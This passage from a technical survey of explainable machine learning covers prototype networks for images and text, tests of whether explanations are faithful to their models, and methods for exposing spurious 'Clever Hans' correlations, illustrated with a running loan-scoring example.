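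After training, Nauta and colleagues remove the end points that hardly favour any class, along with prototypes that are no longer needed. They can then send each photograph down a single path without losing accuracy. A tree for the 200 bird species has about 200 prototypes, and an average photograph passes only eight of them. The tree can identify a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. Using an absent feature as evidence brings back the negative reasoning that Chen and colleagues tried to remove, but it is easy to follow here because each question has a definite place in the sequence.

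ProtoPool, another early successor, lets classes share prototypes. As *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* explains, each class has a fixed number of slots, and training gradually fills each slot with one prototype from a common pool. Two species with black wings can then share a wing prototype. ProtoPool also subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the photograph from its highest similarity, so a prototype that matches every patch equally scores zero. In the 2025 comparison, it used only 205 prototypes for the birds, a tenth as many as ProtoPNet, but its accuracy was 67%, compared with ProtoPNet's 70%. Its prototypes also overlapped most with the background, which is easy to share because many species appear in front of the same leaves and sky.

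In PIP-Net, each position in a patch's embedding stands for one prototype, so there are no stored lists of numbers to compare with patches. A softmax across the positions encourages each patch to belong to only one prototype. During training, the network receives two altered versions of the same photograph, for instance with different colours, and a loss term rewards it for assigning matching patches to the same prototype. The class weights can't be negative. PIP-Net had the highest accuracy in the 2025 comparison, 74%. It used 858 prototypes for the birds, and an average photograph activated 68 of them. A drawback is that no projection ties a prototype to a real patch, so people have to infer its meaning from the patches that activate it most.

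All the accuracies in that comparison are low, partly because the researchers trained every model under the same conditions rather than the best conditions for each. They estimate that their ProtoPNet results are 5% to 10% below those originally reported, and they attribute most of the gap to shorter embeddings.

### Designs from 2026

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) adds prototypes to an already trained image network. It leaves the embedding unchanged and learns a codebook, a set of typical embeddings, by repeatedly assigning each patch to the closest entry and moving each entry towards the patches assigned to it. A new final layer with no negative weights then computes the class scores from the patches' similarity to these entries. Janusz and colleagues call the prototypes grounded in the training data, but the grounding is weaker than ProtoPNet's because an entry tends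 towards the average of its patches and need not equal any of them.

Leaving the embedding unchanged nearly halves the training time per pass through the data. It also lets ProtoQuant handle ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes on which earlier prototype networks did poorly. Its accuracy there was 0.6 to 3.0 points below that of the ordinary networks it was built on. Limiting each class to its ten most heavily weighted prototypes makes the explanations easier to read, but on the bird dataset it lowered accuracy to 67.2%, from 87.8% with the whole codebook. Further training brought accuracy back to 86.1%.

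OPAL, by Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), fixes the prototypes before training begins. Each class gets five coordinates of its own, so 200 species need a space with 1,000 dimensions. Each prototype is a direction along one coordinate. The network applies a softmax across the coordinates at every location in the photograph, takes the maximum of each coordinate over all locations, and scales the resulting list z to length 1. A class's score is the negative distance from z to the class's anchor, a point that gives its five coordinates equal weight. The distance is 0 for a photograph that activates all five equally and 1.05 for one that activates just one, which encourages the network to use several parts of the bird. Because the prototypes never move, OPAL needs no projection and no clustering or separation terms, and it trains in a single stage with cross-entropy alone.

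In OPAL, a prototype is a coordinate rather than an example, and it means nothing until training has linked it to part of an image. Users see the patches that activate it, both in the photograph and in others of the same class. The distance to another class's anchor is never more than 1.41, so with 200 classes, the published formula gives even a perfect match a probability of only 2%. The probability therefore does not measure confidence, though the ranking of the classes is informative.

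The table gives the accuracies that Carretero and colleagues report, then those for ProtoQuant. Both groups use ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small modern image network, as the ordinary model.

| Accuracy (%) | Birds | Cars | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (Carretero and colleagues) | 84.2 | 87.8 | 85.3 | 95.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 86.1 | 77.4 | 92.1 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2 | 86.6 | 58.9 | 17.5 |
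| ProtoPool | 85.5 | 88.9 | 71.7 | 92.7 |
| PIP-Net | 84.3 | 88.2 | 80.8 | 91.8 |
| OPAL | 85.6 | 90.3 | 86.9 | 96.1 |
| Ordinary network (Janusz and colleagues) | 88.4 | 92.4 | 92.0 | 97.1 |
| ProtoQuant | 87.6 | 92.6 | 91.2 | 97.0 |

OPAL beats its ordinary network on all four datasets, while ProtoQuant does slightly worse than its own on three. Yet ProtoQuant is more accurate than OPAL on all four. The two groups' ordinary networks differ in accuracy by up to 6.7 points, although they have the same design. The gap is wider for ResNet-50, an older network. OPAL's largest gain, 12.4 points on the cars, is over a ResNet-50 with 71.9% accuracy, while Janusz and colleagues report 89.0% for theirs. OPAL may therefore beat ordinary networks largely because those networks were poorly trained. The safer conclusion is that a prototype network can now come within about a point of a well-trained ordinary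 one on these four datasets.

The older designs' figures are less comparable because they probably come from base networks other than ConvNeXt-Tiny. On the birds, ProtoPNet's 79.2% matches the result Chen and colleagues published for ResNet-34, and the *ProtoQuant* paper lists ProtoPool's 85.5% as a ResNet-50 result.

Lin and Wright's design, DAPL, addresses the problem of duplicate prototypes. It has ten attention heads, each of which combines information from across the photograph differently, and it pairs each head with one of a class's ten prototypes. The wing prototype and the beak prototype then receive different inputs, which makes them less likely to both match the wing. An extra loss term penalises prototypes that respond mostly to the background, but it requires an outline of the bird in each training photograph.

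Lin and Wright measured diversity with a score that falls when prototypes overlap or crowd onto a few parts of the bird. The score rose from 0.15 for ProtoPNet to 0.43 for DAPL, and accuracy from 76.1% to 81.7%. Chen and colleagues had reported 80.1% for ProtoPNet and 82.2% for the ordinary version of the same base network, on cropped photographs, so DAPL has not been shown to beat an ordinary network. DAPL also still has 2,000 prototypes. Lin and Wright found that accuracy was best when they tolerated some response to the background, which they attribute to useful context at the edge of the bird.

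### Sentences as prototypes

In text, a prototype can be a typical sentence. Earlier prototype networks for text, such as ProtoLens and one by Hong and colleagues, classify texts directly, usually with older language models such as BERT. *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) introduced ProtoSurE, which instead imitates a large language model's classifications. Because ProtoSurE is a post hoc surrogate, its prototypes explain its own calculation exactly, but they explain the language model's only as far as the two agree.

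ProtoSurE splits a text into sentences, embeds each one, and compares it with prototypes that start as the centres of clusters of training sentences. It displays the training sentence closest to each prototype to show people what the prototype means. In one hotel review, a sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a cleanliness prototype. That prototype's weight for "positive" is 0.95, so the sentence adds 0.92 × 0.95 ≈ 0.87 to the positive score. Sentences about the service and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45. The total of 2.02 exceeds the negative score of 0.45, so ProtoSurE classifies the review as positive.

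Feature attribution also helps train ProtoSurE. Before training, Wei and colleagues compute how much each word contributed to the language model's classification and give influential words more weight in the sentence embeddings. ProtoSurE then agreed with the language models on 89.6% of texts on average and came close to its best performance with as few as 128 training examples. Agreement varied widely, from 98.6% for one model on hotel reviews to 70.2% for another on encyclopedia topics. The four main language models had only three to eight billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. The method also scores each sentence separately and adds up the results, so it would probably misread a review whose last sentence reveals that the earlier praise described only the hotel's brochure.

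### The gap for tabular data

A network that compares whole table rows is easy to build. Suppose it stored customers 2 and 4 as its prototypes and applied ProtoPNet's similarity and initial weights to income and debt. Q's squared distance is 1 from customer 4 and 32 from customer 2, so the similarities are 0.69 and 0.03, and the probability of refusal is 0.73. Citing customer 4 would then be a faithful explanation. But this model would differ from the bank's formula (it would approve R, for example), and citing customer 4 still wouldn't show which of the matching values counted.

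Showing that requires prototypical parts, and tables don't divide into parts as naturally as photographs. A bird's beak always occupies a patch of neighbouring pixels in a photograph. The order of a table's columns is arbitrary, so any combination of them could form a part, with any range of values for each. Karolczak and Stefanowski add that tables mix numbers, such as debt, with categories, such as occupation, and the two have no common scale for measuring distance.

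They also explain the limits of the few existing attempts. One requires users to supply examples and counterexamples of every concept, so it can't discover a concept nobody has thought of. Another, MEDIC, relies on the normal ranges of laboratory tests, so it doesn't transfer to loans. TabCBM selects groups of features but ignores their values. It could identify that income and debt matter together, but that description applies equally to Q and to customer 1, who has a high income and low debt.

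A general version would have to translate its learned numbers back into readable limits, such as "income below 4". Projection onto a real customer wouldn't achieve this, because a customer has a single income, such as 3, rather than a range. Accuracy is another obstacle, since even neural networks without prototypes often do worse on tables than boosted decision trees.

Researchers also lack tables with known parts for testing such a network, so Karolczak and Stefanowski propose generating artificial ones with the parts built in. The bank's formula is a small example, with "income below 4 and debt above 5" as the part to find. But the six past customers wouldn't be enough to find it, because "years at address below 4 and debt above 5" fits their scores equally well.

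## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

The bank can check an explanation of Q's refusal by reading its formula. Nobody can read a neural network that way, so researchers either try the explanation method on a model they already understand, or change the model or its input and check whether the explanation fits what happens.

### Models with a known answer

The most direct test uses a model whose workings the tester already knows. The tester writes a formula, or generates data that follow one, then runs the explanation method and compares the result with the formula. On the loan model, Shapley values with independently filled features pass this test, but conditional Shapley values fail because they credit years at address.

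Such a test can check an explanation only where the formula determines the answer. The bank's formula doesn't determine how to split the 12-point deduction between income and debt, so the test can't show which split is right.

For images, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth created *FunnyBirds* (2023), a set of computer-drawn birds with removable parts. A tester can redraw a bird without its beak, measure how far the class score drops, and compare that drop with the beak's importance in the explanation.

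A failed test counts against the explanation method only if the trained model learned the intended rule. Suppose years at address fits the six customers' records as well as income does, and a model trained on their scores learned to use years at address instead of income. A faithful attribution would credit years at address, but a tester who compared it with the bank's formula would wrongly reject it. Tests that plant a spurious signal in the training data run the same risk. A method that passes on three features may still fail on a network with millions of internal numbers.

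### Randomising the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a minimum requirement for attributions drawn as heat maps over an image. If a map explains what a network has learned, then destroying what it has learned should change the map. The test has three steps:

1. Compute the map for a photograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output.
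3. Compute the map again after each replacement and measure how much it still resembles the original.

An explanation fails this test if it stays the same after the model's weights are randomized. Suppose a method explains a loan decision by how far the applicant is from the average customer. For Q it reports −2 for income and +3 for debt. If the bank replaced the 5 and the −4 in its formula with random numbers, Q's score would become meaningless, but the explanation would not change. Adebayo and colleagues found something similar with guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but passes back only positive signals. Its maps barely changed when the weights were randomized, while maps of plain gradients did change. The guided backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any trained model.

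Later work disputed what both passing and failing the test show. Binder and colleagues, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023), showed that uninformative, noise-like maps pass easily. They also defended some of the methods that fail. When only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still pass the same strong signals upward and affect the output, so even a faithful map should partly resemble the original. Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), objected that the result also depends on the task. If a photograph contains only one object that could matter, maps of two very different networks may both highlight it.

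The test therefore works best for ruling out maps that don't explain the model. A map fails if it stays the same after every layer is randomised, on a task where different models would rely on different parts of the image. Passing is only a minimum requirement, so a map that changes may still be a poor explanation.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced deletion and insertion curves in *RISE* (2018). For deletion, the tester ranks the pixels by attribution and replaces them with a neutral colour a few at a time, starting with the highest. The tester then plots the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the ranking is right, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

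We can run the deletion test on Q by replacing one feature at a time with the average customer's value, an income of 5 or a debt of 4. Since Q was refused, the score should rise quickly. It rises from 15 to 39 if we replace debt first, but only to 37 if we replace income first. This agrees with the Shapley values, which put debt (−16) ahead of income (−14). But if we take the replacements from the average approved customer, with an income of 7 and a debt of 2.3, the score rises to 45.7 with debt first and 47 with income first. The same Shapley values fail this second test, even though they are correct, because their background data was all six customers and the test used only the three approved ones.

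A tester can avoid that mismatch by using the same comparison for the attribution and the test. Unnatural inputs are harder to avoid. A network trained on photographs has probably never processed a bird with a grey square where its wing should be, so a drop in probability may come from the missing wing or from the strange square. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) compared several ways of filling such gaps. They tested classifiers including PDiscoFormer, which divides a bird into parts and reports the evidence from each. The evidence it reported for a part was still 66% of the original after they covered the part with the average colour, and 108% after they blurred it instead.

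The curves also depend on how the model reacts to half-empty pictures. In the same study, B-cos ViT, a network whose class score is an exact sum over pixels, had the lowest insertion score of nine methods, at 37%. Grad-CAM, a post hoc heat map for ordinary networks, scored 80%, even though it is unlikely to describe its model better than an exact sum does. These scores are therefore safer for comparing two explanations of one model than for comparing explanations of different models.

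Retraining can make a network familiar with the gaps left by deleted pixels. Sara Hooker and colleagues, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), deleted the highest-ranked pixels from all the training images and trained a new network on what was left. The new network's accuracy shows how much information those pixels held, but not how much the original network relied on them. The same limit applies to removing a feature from the loan model and retraining it.

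### What no attribution can guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that some questions about a model have no reliable answer in its attributions, even if the attributions are exact. The theorems make three assumptions:

- The method is complete, which is another name for the efficiency property of Shapley values (the attributions add up to the whole difference).
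- The method is linear, as Shapley values also are.
- The set of possible models is moderately rich. It is enough if it contains functions made of many straight pieces, which neural networks can represent.

Integrated gradients satisfy the first two as well. Now suppose that someone has to decide between two claims about the model near Q, such as "a slightly higher income would raise the score" and "a slightly higher income would lower it". They see only the attributions. Call their worst-case chance of recognising the first claim when it is true the sensitivity, and their worst-case chance of recognising the second the specificity. The theorem says that, whatever rule they use to read the attributions:

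sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin and ignoring the attributions already gives ½ + ½ = 1.

A small change to the bank's formula shows why. Suppose the bank adds a correction of −10 × (income − 3) to the score for incomes between 2.8 and 3.2. The correction shrinks to zero at 2.5 and 3.5 and stays zero beyond them. It is also zero at Q's income of 3 and at every past customer's income, so the scores used to compute Q's Shapley values don't change, and income still gets −14. But raising Q's income to 3.2 adds a point under the old formula and subtracts one under the new formula. Any rule that predicts this effect from the −14 alone would give the same answer for both formulas, so it would be wrong about at least one.

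The theorems show that complete and linear attributions are not guaranteed in general to reveal how the model behaves near a case. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the argument to the practical tasks of finding out whether a model depends on a spurious feature and telling a refused applicant what to change.

The theorems give the sensitivity and specificity for the worst model in the set, so they don't show that attributions are usually wrong. Someone who knows more about the model can do better. If the bank's formula were known to be linear, dividing income's attribution by the difference between Q's income and the average income would give the exact number of points per unit of income. The theorems also don't apply to methods that aren't complete, such as the plain gradient, which gives the correct local slope at Q under both formulas. Shapley values still do what they are defined to do,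 which is to divide the difference between Q's score and the average score.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model on the relevant inputs. Here that takes two evaluations, at incomes of 3 and 3.2. A question about many features over a wide range would take many more.

### Why a highlighted patch can depend on the rest of the picture

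Prototype networks compute their class scores from the similarities they display, so they seem to need fewer tests. Their weak point is the picture that shows the user what matched. To draw the box on the photograph, ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the photograph's size and finds the smallest rectangle that contains the highest tenth of the values.

Each cell of the grid corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide in a photograph 224 pixels wide, but the cell's list of numbers depends on a much larger area. A typical convolution combines each position with its immediate neighbours, so this area grows with every layer, and it grows twice as fast each time the network halves the resolution. By the last grid of ResNet-34, a common image network, a cell can depend on a square 899 pixels wide, which is wider than the whole photograph. A prototype may therefore match a wing partly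 because of the sky above it.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured this dependence on the test photographs of the bird dataset:

1. Find the prototype with the highest similarity and draw its box.
2. Leave the pixels inside the box alone. Alter the pixels outside it in 40 small steps, using the gradient to choose changes that lower the similarity.
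3. Compare the similarity, the position of the box, the prototype's rank and the predicted class before and after.

If the similarity depended only on the pixels in the box, it would not fall. The table gives averages over three training runs with ResNet-34. "Box moved" is the share of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them, and "places lost" is the number of prototypes from other classes that overtook the original one.

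| | Similarity lost | Box moved | Places lost | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 13.5 | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 12.7 | 82.5%, 70.4% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 4.5 | 80.8%, 76.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 2.9 | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| ProtoPNet, masked training | 5.0% | 16.7% | 1.8 | 78.6%, 77.0% |
| ProtoPNet, masked training and alignment loss | 1.7% | 8.5% | 1.6 | 76.5%, 74.0% |

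TesNet, another successor of ProtoPNet, projects patches onto the prototypes instead of measuring distances, and Sacha and colleagues think this is why it did well. The last two rows show their remedies. Masked training fills up to six random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training images, so the network can't rely on distant context. The alignment loss runs each photograph through the network a second time with everything outside the matched region blacked out, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. This loss adds about 40% to training time.

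Masked training alone removed most of ProtoPNet's misalignment and made it more accurate. Adding the alignment loss reduced the misalignment further but eliminated the gain in accuracy. Neither remedy helped ProtoPool much, and its box still moved by 30% when both were used.

These worst-case figures show that pixels outside the box can change a match, but they don't measure how much those pixels contribute to an ordinary one. Good scores are also hard to interpret. Janusz and colleagues tested two newer models, InfoDisent and ProtoQuant. InfoDisent lost only 0.1% of its similarity and its box hardly moved, yet its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 67.2%. ProtoQuant, on a small transformer network, lost 0.07% of its similarity and 0.35 points of accuracy, but its box moved by 20%. ProtoQuant puts its similarities through a sharp softmax, which may keep many of them so close to their maximum that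 the gradient is too small to guide the attack. If so, part of the good result would reflect a weak attack.

### Similarity that people don't see

Even a correctly placed box doesn't show what the network treated as similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested this on ProtoPNet in two experiments in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021). In the first, they added carefully chosen noise, too faint for people to notice, to a photograph of a bird, and a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach. In the second, they used JPEG compression, which leaves traces that people rarely notice. Those traces changed ProtoPNet's similarity scores, so two photographs that looked the same to a person could match a prototype to different degrees.

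The noise result shows only that someone can fool the network deliberately. The compression result matters more in practice because image collections often mix files from different sources. If a hospital's scans of one disease all came from a machine that compressed its images, a prototype network could match new scans by their compression. The display would show two similar-looking patches of tissue, and a doctor would naturally assume that the network had matched the tissue.

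A simple check is to alter a photograph in ways that people consider irrelevant, such as compressing it or slightly changing its colour, and see whether its similarity to the prototype changes. If it does, the prototype's picture doesn't fully describe what the prototype detects. Passing the check rules out only the alterations that were tested.

### Removing the parts that a classifier credits

Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, mix information even more freely than convolutional ones. They cut a photograph into patches, and a mechanism called attention lets each patch's embedding draw on every other patch. Tomczyk and colleagues tested whether the parts that such classifiers credit are the parts that matter:

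1. For each part of the bird, record how much the classifier says it contributed to the predicted class.
2. Remove the part, run the classifier again and record the effect.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the claimed contributions and the actual effects.

A correlation of 0 means the explanation does not help predict the effect of removing a part. The deletion and insertion gains in the table show how much the curves improved, in percentage points, when the parts were ordered by the explanation instead of at random. Each score comes from 200 bird photographs.

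| | Rank correlation | Deletion gain | Insertion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.17 | 10.7 | 9.5 |
| ProtoPFormer | 0.14 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| ProtoViT | 0.11 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| PDiscoFormer | 0.34 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues' network | 0.23 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| SOP | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| IsoPartFormer (new) | 0.94 | 15.7 | 16.7 |

ProtoPNet's gains are respectable despite its low correlation. The parts it ranks highest probably often matter, while the rest of its ranking is close to arbitrary.

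IsoPartFormer is Tomczyk and colleagues' own design. It divides the bird into up to six parts and computes each part's embedding from that part's patches alone. It also scores each pair of parts, and the class score is the exact sum of the part and pair terms. Its correlation of 0.94 is slightly inflated, because the test removed a part's patches from the network's input, which is how IsoPartFormer itself handles parts. When the test painted over the pixels instead, the correlation was 0.90. A version with the same parts but ordinary attention had a correlation of only 0.31 on the painted photographs, which is good evidence that mixing information, rather than the choice of parts, makes the explanations unreliable.

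IsoPartFormer also passes the randomisation test. Replacing its prototypes with random ones reduced the correlation between the old and new explanations from 1 to 0. This was almost certain to happen, because the explanation consists of the terms of the class score. Swapping parts between birds is a harder test. When Tomczyk and colleagues gave a bird a part from another species, the term for that part favoured the bird's original species in 3% of cases. With ordinary attention it did so in 86%, because the new part's embedding also contained information from the rest of the bird.

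To measure how much the older classifiers depend on such leaks, Tomczyk and colleagues ran each explained region through the network on its own. ProtoPNet's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 42.6%, and ProtoViT's from 82.5% to 0.7%. Retraining under these conditions raised accuracy only to 54.3% and 15.4%. Tomczyk and colleagues acknowledge that, because isolated regions are unfamiliar inputs, the size of the fall doesn't equal the share of the decision that depends on leaks. But when they treated the whole photograph as a single region, both classifiers were almost exactly as accurate as before, so the procedure itself doesn't reduce accuracy.

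ProtoViT's collapse is a reason to be cautious about good scores on the spatial misalignment benchmark. On that benchmark, a version of ProtoViT tested by Janusz and colleagues lost only 2.9% of its similarity and 2.6 points of accuracy. The two versions may differ in their base networks, but a classifier can evidently withstand small changes outside its boxes and still need what lies outside them to work.

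The most striking leak was in the network from *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025). Built on a very large transformer, the network classified 90% of the birds correctly from the background patches alone and 9% from the bird's patches alone. Built on a smaller transformer, it classified 3% correctly from the background alone. The large network apparently stores its evidence about the bird in the background patches, and attention then carries that evidence to the bird's patches, which the explanation highlights.

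### Consistency and stability

*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduced two more scores, which test whether a prototype keeps the same meaning from one photograph to the next. Both use the bird dataset's annotations, which mark where the beak, wings and other parts are in each photograph, to identify the part that each prototype highlights. Consistency is the percentage of prototypes that highlight the same part across different photographs, and stability is the percentage that highlight the same part with and without noise added to the photograph.

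In papers from 2026, Tomczyk and colleagues report a consistency score of 2.5 for ProtoPNet, while Carretero and colleagues report 28.3. Both groups follow the 2022 definitions, and their stability scores are almost equal, at 54.6 and 56.7. A large difference in procedure would probably have affected stability too.

The base network is the more likely explanation. Tomczyk and colleagues put ProtoPNet on CaiT-XXS, a small vision transformer. Carretero and colleagues reused published results where they could, and those for ProtoPNet almost certainly come from a convolutional network. Attention would produce this pattern because it can give every patch information about the whole bird. The best match can then land on the wing in one photograph and the tail in the next, but it will still tend to stay in the same place when someone adds noise to a single photograph. Scores can also vary among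 convolutional networks. In *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024), one method's consistency ranges from 44.6 to 56.3 across five of them.

This explanation is unproven, as neither group tested ProtoPNet on both kinds of network under one procedure. Cropping may also contribute, because Tomczyk and colleagues gave ProtoPNet whole photographs, which contain more background for prototypes to match. Using a transformer doesn't always lower consistency to 2.5, since ProtoPFormer, which restricts its prototypes to small neighbourhoods of patches, scored 23.4 on the same transformer. Until someone compares the two kinds of network directly, a consistency score applies to a prototype method together with its base network, and ranking methods across the two papers would be a mistake.

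Consistency scores can reveal problems that accuracy doesn't. When Carretero and colleagues removed the two steps that tie each of OPAL's prototypes to one place in the photograph, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3. A consistent prototype may still be unfaithful. For example, a prototype that always highlighted the head but took its evidence from the sky would get a perfect consistency score. Zhu and colleagues' network comes close to this. Its consistency is 63.0, the highest of the older classifiers in Tomczyk and colleagues' comparison, but its parts kept 86% of their evidence after being painted over.

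Zhu and colleagues added a distinctiveness score, which is 1 minus the average overlap between the boxes of a class's prototypes. If two of three boxes coincide and the third overlaps neither, the average overlap is ⅓ and the score is ⅔. They point out that prototypes scattered over the background would also score well, so they pair the score with a measure of how much of the object the prototypes cover.

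### What "faithful by design" covers

Supporters of prototype networks often describe their explanations as faithful by design. Sacha and colleagues call ProtoPNet's explanations "highly faithful" before measuring how far the boxes mislead. The description is correct for the last step. In the earlier example with two classes, the score for class A is 2.40 + 0.69 − 0.55 − 0.14 = 2.40, and changing any of these terms changes the score by the same amount. This isn't true of the values in a SHAP chart of an ordinary network, because the network never uses the attributions.

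But alongside the numbers, a user sees a box around a wing next to a wing from a training photograph, and concludes that the wing contributed the 2.40. That conclusion also requires the similarity to come from the pixels in the box and to reflect something a person would recognise as similar, and the design guarantees neither. Carretero and colleagues call the patch that OPAL highlights "the exact evidence" for a prototype's contribution. The patch does match an exact position in the network's last grid, but OPAL uses convolutional networks, so the numbers at that position can depend on pixels outside the patch. The paper's consistency and stability scores don't measure this.

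The loan network that stored customers 2 and 4 as prototypes compares income and debt directly, so an applicant who looks at customer 4's record sees the same values that the network uses. When a network compares embeddings of pictures instead, a person who looks at the pictures doesn't see the values being compared.

IsoPartFormer narrows the gap with a modest loss of accuracy, scoring 91.9% on the birds against 92.6% for the version with ordinary attention. It needs about 3.5 times as much computation as a single pass through its base network. Its guarantee also applies only after it has divided the bird into parts, a step that uses the whole photograph. When Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part and let the system divide the altered photograph again, the correlation between claims and effects fell from 0.93 to 0.62. Replacing the background with one from another photograph changed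 none of the predictions when the division stayed fixed, but changed 21.5% of them when the system divided the altered photograph again.

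## Finding and correcting a model's wrong reasons

A faithful explanation can show that a model gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. The usual cause is a spurious signal, an input pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. Ordinary accuracy tests rarely reveal the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test data often contain the same spurious signals as the training data, so a model that relies on them still scores well.

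Suppose the bank trains a new model on its six past customers, and the model learns the alternative formula with years at address in place of income. An applicant with an income of 8 and a debt of 2 who has just moved house now scores 32 instead of 72, and the bank refuses. An analyst could find and fix the fault in five steps:

1. Suspect a wrong reason. Q's Shapley values are now −16 for debt, −14 for years at address and 0 for income.
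2. Confirm it. Raising Q's years at address from 3 to 8, and changing nothing else, lifts the score from 15 to 52, enough for approval.
3. Locate the source. Years at address equals income in all six training records, so nothing in them favours income.
4. Correct the model. The analyst can delete the column and retrain, or add records of people who have recently moved.
5. Recheck the model on people whose income and years at address differ. On customers like the first six, the faulty model and the old formula give identical scores.

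Skipping the second step is risky because conditional Shapley values assign credit to years at address even under the old formula. An analyst who trusted them would try to fix a model that had nothing wrong with it.

| Step | Feature attribution | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | A map of what counted in one input | A list of what the model learned to look for |
| Confirm | A feature to change before running the model again | A patch to cover, remove or paste in |
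| Locate | Groups of cases with similar maps | The training images that match a prototype best |
| Correct | A penalty for relying on features marked irrelevant | Removal of a prototype, or a penalty for relearning it |
| Recheck | New maps for cases where signal and label disagree | A new list, which may contain a new spurious signal |

### Snow, stray words and image tags

The best-known success in exposing a model's wrong reasons involved a classifier that recognised wolves by snow. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Two predictions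 were wrong, one for a wolf without snow and one for a husky with snow. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME explanations of the same photographs, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The task was easy in one respect, because snow is simple to see and name. The study also had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the improvement.

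A second experiment used a more realistic fault. Two classifiers sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. The first had learned from headers and authors' names, and the researchers had removed many such words from the second one's training data. The first classifier scored higher on held-out posts from the same collection (94.0% to 88.6%) but lower on websites about the same two subjects (57.3% to 69.0%). People with no machine learning expertise could usually pick the better classifier from LIME explanations of six posts, even though it had scored lower on the held-out posts.

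Such people could also repair the first classifier. In three rounds of under four minutes each, they marked words that seemed irrelevant, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words. Its accuracy on the websites improved, and it improved more when people reviewed posts that an algorithm had chosen to together cover many important words than when they reviewed random posts.

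The choice of cases matters because a fault may affect only a few of them. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) planted a fault in a classifier of film reviews by deleting every negative training review that contained the word "movie". On test reviews with that word, accuracy fell to 47.5%, about chance. But fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contained the word, so a person who read 20 randomly chosen explanations would more likely than not miss the fault.

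Clustering heat maps is a way to search a whole dataset. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, named the problem after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Their method, SpRAy, works as follows:

1. Compute a heat map for every image of a class. SpRAy uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the model. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive 4 and 2.
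2. Shrink the maps to a common small size.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering, which treats the maps as a network of neighbours and looks for parts with few links between them.
4. Use the eigenvalues, numbers that the clustering produces, to judge how many groups are clearly separate. A large jump between successive eigenvalues suggests distinct groups, which a person then inspects.

One classifier's maps for "horse" on a public collection of 9,963 photographs fell into four groups. One group highlighted horses and riders, another highlighted hurdles, and the other two highlighted a source tag in the corner of portrait-oriented or landscape-oriented pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the fault by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture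 of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

The clusters also exposed a fault in a second model, a neural network that recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make their pictures square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this fault when they inspected the heat maps for all 20 classes by eye, so it is better evidence for the method than the horse tag, which they had already found from individual maps.

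Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, apply a similar idea to sound. They collect the moments that explanations mark as important, look for sounds that recur among them, and have people review the results. In tests with and without planted correlations, the method exposed shortcuts such as a classifier's use of laughter to predict applause.

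### Searching without knowing the signal

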